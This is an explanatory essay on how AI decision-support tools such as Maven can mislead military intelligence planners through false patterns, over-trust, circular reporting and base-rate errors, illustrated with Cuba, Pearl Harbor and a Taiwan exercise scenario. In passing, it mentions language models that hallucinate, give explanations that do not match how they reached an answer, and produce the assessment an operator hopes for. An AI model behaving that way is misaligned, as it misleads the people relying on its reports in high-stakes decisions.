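# How AI analysis can mislead military planners: false patterns, over-trust and misread warnings

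## How machine analysis reaches a military decision

Armed forces collect far more intelligence than their staffs can review, and they increasingly leave the first review to software. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers an assessment or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. It may mark vehicles in a drone video, rank possible targets, estimate the chance of unrest in a country or draft part of a general's morning briefing. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that Palantir builds for the US Defense Department.

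The same tools can analyze warning signals, which are observations that may indicate hostile preparation, such as a troop movement, an intercepted message or a sensor alert. A system can produce a false pattern, an apparent connection in the data that isn't real, and planners who accept it may mistake an exercise or a shipment for the start of an attack. Officers can also dismiss a correct machine warning, or miss a real attack because the system gave no warning.

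### Three kinds of system

Sensor classifiers attach labels to images, radar returns or sounds. Developers train the model on many labelled examples, and it then gives each new object a score for each label. Ideally the scores are well calibrated, so that labels given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A typical error occurs when the scene differs from the training examples. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Similarly, a classifier trained on images of lorries in a desert might label snow-covered farm machinery as missile launchers, and the screen may show no sign of the error.

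Statistical forecasting tools search past cases for combinations of indicators that preceded an event, then use current indicators to estimate the probability of another. The contractor Leidos advertises one that forecasts instability up to five years ahead. These tools typically err by learning from too few cases. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of known instances of an event like an uprising, orders of magnitude fewer than there are of weather events. With so few cases, some indicator will match the outcome by chance.

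A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It can answer questions, summarise sources and draft reports. Its characteristic error is the hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as a report that a ship visited a port on a particular date when no visit took place. Models can also give false explanations for their answers. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which a model's explanation matched the user's expectations better than it matched the process that produced the answer. They also cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

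Real products chain these kinds of analysis together. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which detections from drone sensors went to a language-model assistant, which then recommended next steps. If the classifier that produced the detections mislabels a lorry, the language model can summarise its input faithfully and still be wrong.

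### One image, six steps

Suppose a satellite photographs a harbour where forty lorries stand beside two landing ships. The harbour is imaginary, but the tools around it exist.

The raw data in a satellite image are pixels, a time and a set of coordinates. These are already a selection, because somebody chose to point the satellite at, for example, a particular harbour in a particular week. The image doesn't record that choice or show how the harbour looks in an ordinary month. Probasco and colleagues note that one platform can also send so much data from a single area that both people and computers give it too much weight. Few readers question a photograph, and there are too many photographs for people to check them all. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

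A model examines the image first. It might score one blurred rectangle 0.62 for "military lorry" and 0.35 for "civilian lorry". The system passes on the higher-scoring label and drops the other. Staff can then count the labels, and a total such as "38 military lorries" already sounds like a finding. Analysts also have a reason to leave the labels unchanged. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run much of Maven's image analysis, lists among Maven's successes models that meet or exceed human performance in detection and classification. This is the agency's own claim, and it applies only to identifying objects.

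Maven puts a yellow box around each detected object on the screen. Language models can then process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, according to Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, whom CSIS cites. In the harbour example, a model might report that lorry numbers have risen for three weeks, that fuel deliveries have risen too, and that the combination is "consistent with preparation for a landing". That last claim is an inference, which no sensor recorded. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a similar inference in a hypothetical logistics query, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*: "No single document contained that assessment." The inference about the harbour may be a good one, but the report omits the scores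 and the more ordinary explanation that this navy exercises there every spring.

The platform also merges data from many sources, 179 of them in US Central Command's version in 2024, so a claim that rests on one satellite pass can look as if many sources support it. When a model rewords the same observation each time somebody asks, it also becomes easier to mistake repeated versions of one piece of information for independent confirmation, an error called circular reporting.

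The analyst can correct much of this, and the case for the tools is strongest at this step. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that his people used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. An analyst with more time could phone a colleague who knows the harbour. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The analyst confirms that the boxes contain lorries, but nothing on the screen prompts the more useful question of what else would bring lorries to a quay. Headquarters may also use the time saved as a reason to cut staff. Once the analyst approves the result, the next reader sees it as a human judgement, even if the analyst only clicked to accept it.

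The analysis then goes into a formatted report. Commanders want information and analysts want simpler workflows, and Batir told SpaceNews that one answer is "to compress the information". Speed helps with routine work, and MeriTalk reports that one AI agent cut a spot-report process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. But the easiest things to cut are caveats, the source list and the explanations that the analyst considered and rejected. For example, "consistent with preparation for a landing" becomes "landing preparations under way". Under an official heading, readers can't tell the result from a report that ten people debated for a week.

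In 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told Breaking Defense that some of the agency's products now go out on a template that labels their content as entirely machine-generated. The label is a partial remedy because it preserves a fact that reports usually lose. It also means that these products no longer go through an analyst, and Whitworth said they circulate at the highest levels of the US government.

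The commander adds knowledge of political signals and recent actions by friendly forces that nobody lower down has, but is also furthest from the original imagery. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that commanders may come to judge by "model coherence" instead of conditions on the ground. A second opinion is less useful if the second staff works from the same platform.

### The machine's error and the person's trust

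A wrong label does no damage until somebody acts on it, so it helps to distinguish the machine's errors from people's errors in using its output. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that a person would do better to follow.

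| The machine's output | The person goes along with it | The person overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| False warning | Error of commission | The person catches the mistake |
| True warning | Correct warning | Missed attack, through algorithm aversion if the machine had earned trust |
| Silence before a real attack | Error of omission | The person raises the alarm alone |

Relying on a machine is not in itself a bias. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more reliably than they can. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) uses this case to argue that having a human in the loop is not enough of a safeguard, and that the main risk lies in how people use the machine. That seems right for flight computers, whose record is well known. But when nobody has measured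 a system's accuracy, no one can tell how much trust is too much. A good record can also cause problems. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways put more weight on the technology. The technical faults they list include false sensor data fed into the system by an enemy, and models that produce the assessment an operator hopes for. Harm usually requires both a bad output and a person who accepts it. The exception is aversion, in which a person rejects a correct output. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

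### What is in use, and what is only planned

Maven is in daily use, and Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Every US combatant command now has the system, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In earlier exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These numbers mostly measure speed and scale, and they give little idea of how often a label or a summary is wrong.

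Anthropic's Claude has been the language model inside Maven. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and CSIS said it was unclear which company's model would replace it.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a general portal to commercial chatbots for the department's three million staff. It launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that, according to Joint Base San Antonio, was approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. ChatGPT and Grok followed in September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). That month an official claimed more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate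 Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), some of them use it to draft official documents, including reports to Congress. The user counts don't measure how much of this work involves intelligence.

The Department of War (2026) plans to go further. Its AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026 orders seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes. Another, Project Grant, is to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Of the seven, Project Grant comes closest to judging what an opponent is thinking, but the public text does not explain it further. GenAI.mil is to reach all classification levels, and new commercial models are to reach users within 30 days of public release, so staff may have to switch models just after learning where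 one goes wrong. The department lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy is evidence of what the department intends, but it does not establish that the projects work or that commands rely on them.

A memo of 9 March 2026 set out to make Maven a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of that September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Emelia Probasco, lead author of *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training for its users because it was not a program of record.

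Commentators disagree about whether US rules on human control cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways hold that Directive 3000.09, the main policy on autonomous weapons, does not extend to it. Annett and Giordano read the same directive as requiring human involvement in every operational use of AI. The narrower reading is more plausible. Kahn describes US policy as requiring appropriate levels of human judgement, which is a looser standard than human involvement in every use.

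Outside the United States, the firmest evidence comes from countries at war. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and generate recommendations. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Accounts of how people reviewed these recommendations conflict. Probasco and colleagues quote a press report that staff stopped checking targets one by one after October 2023, while Kahn and colleagues think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. NATO allies use Maven. The public record on China consists mostly of vendors' offers and procurement calls, such as one for a decision-making model at battalion and company level. Japan set a target of faster AI-assisted decisions by 2027. A Russian statement from 2023 anticipated AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", but this is an aspiration,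 and it is impossible to achieve in strategic warning.

### Why warning is harder than finding a target

A second satellite pass can confirm whether a lorry is on a quay, and developers can collect thousands of labelled pictures to train a model to detect one. But strategic warning concerns what another government intends, which images cannot show. The same lorries and landing ships would gather for an invasion, for an exercise, or for an exercise staged to look like an invasion.

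Sometimes there is no fact to find because the leader has not decided yet, which Probasco and colleagues call irreducible uncertainty. Thousands of coin tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they don't help predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's movements to predicting an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. This part of their 2024 paper's argument does not depend on the quality of the model, so the large improvements in language models since then do not affect it.

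Opponents also hide their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with, so data are scarcest on what a warning system most needs to detect. Attacks are even rarer. The base rate, which is how often an event occurs before taking any particular warning into account, is close to zero for a surprise attack by one given state on another in any given week. Experience is slow to correct the system, because a staff that acts on a warning may deter the attack, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the warning was right or a false alarm.

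The response can also do harm. If forces go on alert because of a mistaken warning, another state may see the alert as a provocation, even if no hostility was intended. If that state responds in kind, the result can be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more serious without either side intending or expecting it.

Careful wording can reduce some of this risk. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that shows "a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that says unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second because it describes past cases and leaves the prediction to a person. The planner would still need to know how many cases there were, since the figure could be based on only ten.

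## Why searching for rare threats produces false patterns

### What one alarm is worth

A planner who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that an attack is really in preparation. The figures that come with a warning system usually describe something else, namely how often it raises an alarm when preparation is under way. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two:

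P(preparation | alarm) = P(alarm | preparation) × P(preparation) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(preparation) is the base rate, and P(alarm) covers true and false alarms together.

In an invented example, a rival state is preparing an attack in 1 week out of 1,000. A warning system detects 95% of those weeks and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, the system would flag 95 of the 100 weeks of preparation and 1,998 of the 99,900 quiet weeks. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms would be real, so each alarm would have about a 4.5% chance of indicating real preparation.

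That alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance of a real threat from 0.1% to 4.5%. But a planner who reads "95% detection" as "95% likely" overstates that chance about twentyfold, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Better detection would barely make the alarms more reliable. Even if the system caught every real case, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 32%. For half the alarms to be correct, the system could raise only about one false alarm in 20 years. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false-alarm rate also limits software that watches computer networks for intruders, and that a low enough rate may be unattainable. In a less extreme example from UT Austin's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the software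 is 90% accurate, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

The base rate also changes with events. If a political crisis has already raised the chance of preparation to 1 in 50, the same alarm raises it to about 49%. A commander who knows about the crisis should therefore put the probability higher than a system that uses only the imagery. Nobody knows the base rate of surprise attack, however. If it were 1 in 10,000 weeks in the example, the chance of preparation after an alarm would be less than half of one per cent.

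### When a second report adds nothing

Reports are easier to combine using odds. The system is 47.5 times as likely to raise an alarm in a week of preparation as in a quiet week (95% divided by 2%). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. The odds of preparation start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 47.5 gives about 1 to 21, which is the same 4.5% probability as before.

If a second report arrives that is equally good and independent, the planner multiplies the odds by 47.5 again and gets about 2.3 to 1, or a 69% chance. A third such report would raise the chance to 99%. Reports are independent if a false alarm from one source does not make a false alarm from another more likely.

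If the second report is the first one reworded, it would have arrived whether or not the attack was real. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance of an attack stays at 4.5% however many rewordings follow. This circular reporting can happen without anyone lying. An analyst writes up a satellite alarm, a language model summarises the write-up for a regional briefing, and a second headquarters cites the briefing. The first analyst then counts the citation as a second source and puts the chance of an attack at 69%, although the evidence still supports only 4.5%.

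Many cases fall in between. Suppose two satellites photograph the same harbour on different days, but the same classifier analyses both images. If whatever caused its first false alarm causes another half the time, the second report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and the chance rises to about 8%. The origin of the reports and the possible causes of error in each therefore matter more than the number of reports.

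Sometimes reports really do corroborate each other. In September 1962 a Cuban agent reported secret work, apparently involving missiles, in the mountains near San Cristóbal. Two refugees had described large missiles heading west from Havana. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, recounts how CIA officers combined these reports to choose an area for a U-2 spy plane to photograph. Three human reports like these are much stronger evidence than three summaries of one report, if the people hadn't all heard the same rumour. Photographs were stronger still, because they didn't depend on what anyone had heard.

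### Watching fifty indicators at once

Warning staffs watch many indicators, including fuel deliveries, leave cancellations and radio traffic. Suppose a staff tracks 50 independent indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in a quiet week. The chance that none of them produces a false alarm that week is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

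Three or more indicators will also raise false alarms together in about 8% of quiet weeks, or roughly four weeks a year. Fifty indicators can form 19,600 different trios, and an analyst or a language model can probably find a military explanation for many of them afterwards. A trio explained this way looks impressive mainly because nobody had to specify it in advance.

The staff could tighten each indicator until it gave a false alarm in only 0.04% of quiet weeks, which would bring the combined chance back to 2%. But stricter settings also miss more real preparation. In practice, indicators are not independent. A naval exercise raises fuel deliveries, lorry traffic and radio use at the same time, so false alarms come in clusters that look like strong corroboration.

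Developers face the same problem when they search old data for new indicators. If they test 10,000 meaningless indicators, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass. A second test on fresh data removes most of these, but about 25 will pass again. A third set of data would remove nearly all the rest, but there have been too few wars to provide one.

### Patterns that size alone guarantees

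Any sufficiently large data set must contain some patterns. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) uses this fact to argue against the claim that, with enough data, "the numbers speak for themselves" and nobody needs a theory of causes.

In any party of six people, there will always be three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. Anna, one of the guests, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. If she knows three, and any two of those three know each other, then those two and Anna all know each other. If no two of them know each other, the three are all strangers. The same argument works if she is a stranger to three. Finding such a trio therefore isn't evidence of anything special about the guests, because any six people would produce one.

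Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies unavoidable order, shows that some patterns must appear in any long enough sequence. For example, a daily record might use 0 for a day without radio bursts and 1 for a day with them. The eight-day record 01100110 has no three matching days at equal intervals, but adding a ninth day of either kind creates such a set. All 512 possible nine-day records contain one. Larger sets of evenly spaced matching days, of any chosen size, also become unavoidable once the record is long enough. An analyst who finds bursts at equal intervals might therefore infer a schedule even if coin tosses had produced the record.

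Calude and Longo then ask what share of correlations is spurious, using a narrow definition: a correlation is spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They rely on a result from information theory that hardly any long strings of digits can be compressed much. A string that cannot be compressed counts as random here. For example, fewer than 1 in 10^82 binary strings of 2,048 digits can be shortened by 13.6%. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious.

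The theorems are sound, but they apply less directly to a military archive than this conclusion suggests, partly because they require so much data. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017) repeats the argument and concedes that the required number of data points is "huge". Calude and Longo cite a conjecture that guaranteeing an evenly spaced pattern of length k takes at most 2^(k²) digits. For a pattern of ten, that is about 10^30 digits, more than any archive holds. Chance produces patterns in much less data than the theorems require, so multiple comparisons are the more practical worry for a warning staff.

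A bigger difficulty is that the calculation treats every possible string as equally likely. Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, notes that most digital data come from causal processes. The number of lorries at a harbour depends on working days, tides and budgets, and many of the correlations in such data will be real.

Structure in the data also creates false patterns. According to *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), simple sequences such as steady trends are much more common in natural data than in coin tosses, and two unrelated simple sequences are far more likely to correlate than two complex ones. If lorry numbers and fuel deliveries both rise for three weeks, they will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

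Mathematicians have also turned the argument into a test. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) applies Goodman's formula to voting records from the 1984 US Congress and to trade between countries. The formula gives the smallest number of matching trios that a network of a given size can contain, which is two for the party of six. If there are many more matching trios than the minimum, the data may not be random, although *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* (2018) says only that such correlations "might be not spurious".

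Some philosophers are more optimistic about large datasets. Canali and Ratti credit Pietsch with the most rigorous argument that more data is generally better. He relies on variational induction, which infers causes from how an outcome changes as circumstances vary. Galli (2023) quotes his claim that, when the method's requirements are met, there are enough data to avoid spurious correlations. A parcel company with millions of deliveries might meet those requirements, but a military staff trying to forecast surprise attacks can't, because it has too few attacks to compare. Calude and Longo accept that data mining has many scientific successes, but they object to using it without theory.

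### Why past wars make poor training data

Even simple performance figures are uncertain when there are few cases to measure. If a system detected 19 of the last 20 attacks, its detection rate was 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. Planners would usually have fewer than 20 comparable attacks to test a system on.

Past situations also rarely recur. Calude and Longo cite Kac's lemma, under which the average time before a state recurs is the inverse of its probability. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe the military situation each week, all independent and equally likely to be yes or no. There are about a million combinations, so an exact repeat would take about 20,000 years on average. Analysts therefore settle for near matches, but they then have to judge which differences matter, because they can't determine that from the archive.

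Even models trained on plentiful data can fail when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues point out that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. These models had far more data to learn from than any model of war. Simulated data can make up for a lack of real data only if the simulation is accurate. Engineers can test that for a missile or a ship, but hardly for a government's decision to attack. Probasco and colleagues also cite a review which found that, apart from those based on physics, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

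Brenner (2026), a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, notes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that governments, unlike the weather, adjust to each other's moves. An opponent who learns that fuel deliveries trigger warnings can deliver fuel every month until the indicator is useless. Brenner also cites Handel's paradox: the riskier an attack appears, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky. An attacker can therefore choose a plan because attacks of that kind have a low base rate.

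The Cuban missile crisis shows how gaps in intelligence collection make this worse. On 29 August 1962 a U-2 photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had sent the same type to other client states, so most US officials were concerned but not greatly shocked. On 10 September, fearing an international uproar if Cuba shot down a plane, the White House and State Department restricted the flights. For five weeks U-2s stayed offshore or crossed only small parts of the island, and bad weather also delayed them. Holland's more detailed account shows that flights continued on these safer routes, although Brenner writes that the United States flew no U-2s over Cuba for 38 days.

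Recognisable equipment for the nuclear missiles reached the San Cristóbal area of Cuba on 17 or 18 September. On 19 September a US intelligence estimate reaffirmed the prevailing view that Moscow would not risk putting such missiles there. The U-2 that found the missiles on 14 October flew over ground that nobody had photographed for 45 days. Brenner argues that the analysts went wrong because the Soviets had never done anything like this deployment, and that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

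The lack of photographs should have reassured nobody. If no plane flies over an area, there will be no pictures of missiles there whether or not missiles are present, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, as it is for a reworded report. Even so, according to Holland, officials used photographs from the restricted flights to rebut critics in Congress.

A rule meant to prevent false alarms also contributed. By late August 1962, the CIA was keeping raw reports on the Cuban build-up out of its wider publications unless photo interpreters had confirmed them. This is a sensible way to stop rumours when reconnaissance planes fly regularly, but once the planes avoided western Cuba, the rule also held back true reports. A model trained on those publications would find few reports of missiles in September, and unless somebody had recorded the gap in coverage, it would have no way to determine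 whether the missiles were absent or the reports were just unconfirmed.

### How likely a threat must be before acting

Cuba also supports the argument that a staff should often accept many false alarms, because missing a real attack can be far worse than responding to a false one. A short calculation shows how many it should accept.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Acting on a false warning costs C_false, while failing to act on a true one costs C_miss. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

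p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

C_miss is the loss a particular step would have prevented, so each step has its own threshold. The cost ratios below are invented, and the last two columns use the probabilities from the earlier example.

| Step | Relative cost of the two errors | Act if p exceeds | One alarm (4.5%) | Two independent alarms (69%) |
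|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order another satellite pass | A miss costs 200 times as much | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Quietly raise alert at home bases | A miss costs 50 times as much | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Move troops to the border | A miss costs 5 times as much | 17% | No | Yes |
| Open fire | A false alarm costs 10 times as much | 91% | No | No |

A general can therefore raise the alert on a warning that is probably false and still refuse to fire on one that is probably true. The objection is right about the first two steps but not about opening fire, because a mistaken attack may start the war the warning was supposed to prevent.

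In practice, the harm from a wrong decision depends on what the other side sees. In RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua notes that leaders often need less confidence to respond to events than to interpret them. He would have leaders ask whether a response is visible, is hard to reverse, creates commitments or narrows later options, any of which can raise C_false. Even extra surveillance may be risky, since it can look like preparation for targeting. For the October flights over Cuba, the CIA put the odds of losing a U-2 at 1 in 6.

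The UT Austin slides warn that frequent false alarms can also lead people to disable or ignore a system. In the invented example, the staff gets about one false alarm a year and a real case roughly once in 19 years. An officer could serve a whole career without seeing a true alarm, and might reasonably learn to dismiss them all. Dismissing a true alarm out of that habit would be algorithm aversion.

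*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them. Waiting makes sense for a military staff if independent evidence is likely to arrive in the meantime, but less so if the attack may come first. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater risk.

The calculation also depends on the probability p being well calibrated. If a system reports 95% when the true chance is 4.5%, even the threshold for opening fire won't prevent a mistake. A language model can state such a figure fluently without any evidence, or support it with a hallucinated source.

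### Where machine analysis reduces false alarms

Machines do best on narrow tasks that follow known physical laws and have directly applicable data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of predicting where a ballistic missile will land from its trajectory. Another example is software that works out what ground a sniper could see from a given point. Users can check both against measurements, and neither requires judging intent.

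Machines can also learn what an ordinary week looks like. Quiet weeks far outnumber attacks, so developers can measure a false-alarm rate much more reliably than a detection rate. They can test a new indicator on ten years of quiet weeks, which human analysts rarely have time to do, and discard it if it keeps raising alarms.

AI can also provide independent evidence. If people study the images while software transcribes radio traffic that nobody would otherwise have heard, the two are unlikely to make the same mistake, so agreement between them is strong evidence. Software that records the origin of every claim can also expose circular reporting. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a US intelligence research programme intended to challenge analysts' conclusions and improve their arguments. A tool like this could suggest the ordinary explanation that a formatted report leaves out.

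Such checks could make alarms more reliable in the invented example of the harbour with forty lorries and two landing ships. Suppose software compares each alarm with past exercises and removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but also one-tenth of the true ones. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0.2% and detection to 85.5%, and the chance that an alarm reflects real preparation would rise from 4.5% to 30%. But an opponent who knows about the comparison can schedule the attack during the annual exercise, and the software would then remove the true alarm. The staff could limit this risk by having a person review the removed alarms, especially in a crisis, when the base rate is higher.

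## How a machine assessment can change the reading of a provocation

A warning system can count ships correctly without showing why they are there, which is harder to determine. Governments had this problem long before computers, and scholars worked out most of the theory about it between the 1960s and the 1980s.

### Signals, noise and fear

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, studied why Japan's attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. Her book, *Pearl Harbor* (Stanford University Press, 1962), distinguishes signals, which point to what an opponent is about to do, from noise, which points elsewhere. American agencies had many of the signals. But other evidence suggested a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed some reports, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. An essay from the Hoover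 Institution also finds organisational causes for the failure to foresee the missiles in Cuba.

Hindsight makes such failures look easier to avoid than they were. Wohlstetter writes, in a passage reproduced on a UNC course page (2021), that a signal is clear after the disaster but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. This is a problem for any system that learns from past crises, because whoever labelled the training data already knew which reports had mattered.

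The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence into beliefs they already hold, and tend to see an opponent's actions as more centralised and planned than they are. His 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* explains that even two defensive states can frighten each other, because steps that make one state safer often make its neighbours less safe. Missiles that protect a coast may also be able to reach the country across the water, whose government can't be sure they are only there for defence.

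Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) is based on articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 to bring findings from cognitive psychology to the CIA's analysts. In the chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he warns that analysts may draw conclusions from assumptions about another country's interests instead of from the evidence. His remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each one.

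### One exercise, several explanations

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's new president, Lai Ching-te, took office, China held a large exercise around the island called Joint Sword-2024A. Taiwan reported significant air and naval activity, and governments in the region stepped up their monitoring. No attack followed, but RSIS uses the exercise as an example because, while governments were considering their response, it could plausibly have been a political message, a show of force to coerce Taiwan, a deterrent or preparation for conflict.

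RSIS notes that this was not an AI crisis. But suppose a headquarters in the region had assessed the exercise with a decision-support system that showed "blockade rehearsal, 80%" as the first line on every screen.

That line could anchor the discussion, keeping later estimates too close to it. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Officers who start from 80% might argue about whether the figure should be 70%, even if most of them would have said 30% after looking at the ship movements alone. A colonel's first guess can also anchor a meeting, but the machine's label may arrive before anyone has formed a view. It may also reach several headquarters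 at once, making their later agreement look more independent than it is.

The figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean that there is an 80% chance that Beijing is rehearsing a blockade, or that the system has found 80% of the activities it associates with one. A large political demonstration might involve nearly as many of those activities. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a report on an Australian National University project, Erskine (2025) warns that decision-support systems can bring "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into judgements about whether a war is permissible. A single score has this effect because it leaves out other explanations.

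Heuer's method would put them back. A staff could draw up a table like this one, in which the observations are invented:

| Observation | If it is a political message | If it is a blockade rehearsal | If an attack is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships on several sides of Taiwan | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Field hospitals and blood supplies move to the coast | Unlikely | Possible | Expected |
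| Forces stay after the announced end date | Unlikely | Possible | Expected |

The warships are the most alarming observation, but they don't help anyone choose between the explanations because all three predict them. The hospitals and the end date are more informative, although a careful attacker would try to hide the first and might strike before the second. Software could fill in a table like this as easily as produce one score, so developers could fix this particular problem.

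Most of what sensors collect concerns capability. Images may show that China has enough ships near Taiwan to enforce a blockade, and an exercise meant as a threat displays that capability on purpose. Inferring intention from capability requires an assumption about what Beijing wants and what losses it would accept. In their September 1962 estimate, US analysts assumed that Moscow would not risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. In a machine assessment, a similar assumption may be hidden in the training data or in the words "blockade rehearsal", and planners may never discuss it.

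A language model can then turn the score into a story. If an officer asks what the 80% means, the model might describe inspections of merchant ships, then a ban on fuel deliveries, then an ultimatum. Each added step can only make the whole sequence less likely, because every step has to happen, but readers tend to find the longer story more likely. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, explains that building a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so raises its perceived probability. CIA analysts who used techniques for examining unlikely hypotheses usually ended up taking those hypotheses a little more seriously.

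This effect can be useful. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed surprise on "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few familiar dangers. A model could help counter that obsession if it wrote an equally detailed account of every explanation, but the effect becomes a problem when the staff asks for an account of only one.

The system might produce all this in seconds, and in principle the staff could use the time saved to question the assessment. But RSIS notes that weighing explanations and consulting allies are much harder to speed up than detection, so leaders may feel pressure to act before either is finished. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that machine recommendations are difficult to verify independently when time is short. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst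 who must either alert a leader now or wait to learn more. The right choice depends on both the signals and how the crisis is developing. A faster system helps if the staff uses the extra hours to collect evidence, but it does harm if everyone takes an early alarm as a reason to respond early.

If the headquarters took the reasonable precautions of sending patrol aircraft and calling its allies, Chinese commanders would see new surveillance flights and possibly a coalition forming against them. Their own software might flag both. RSIS warns that decision-makers can end up responding to reactions that their own measures triggered.

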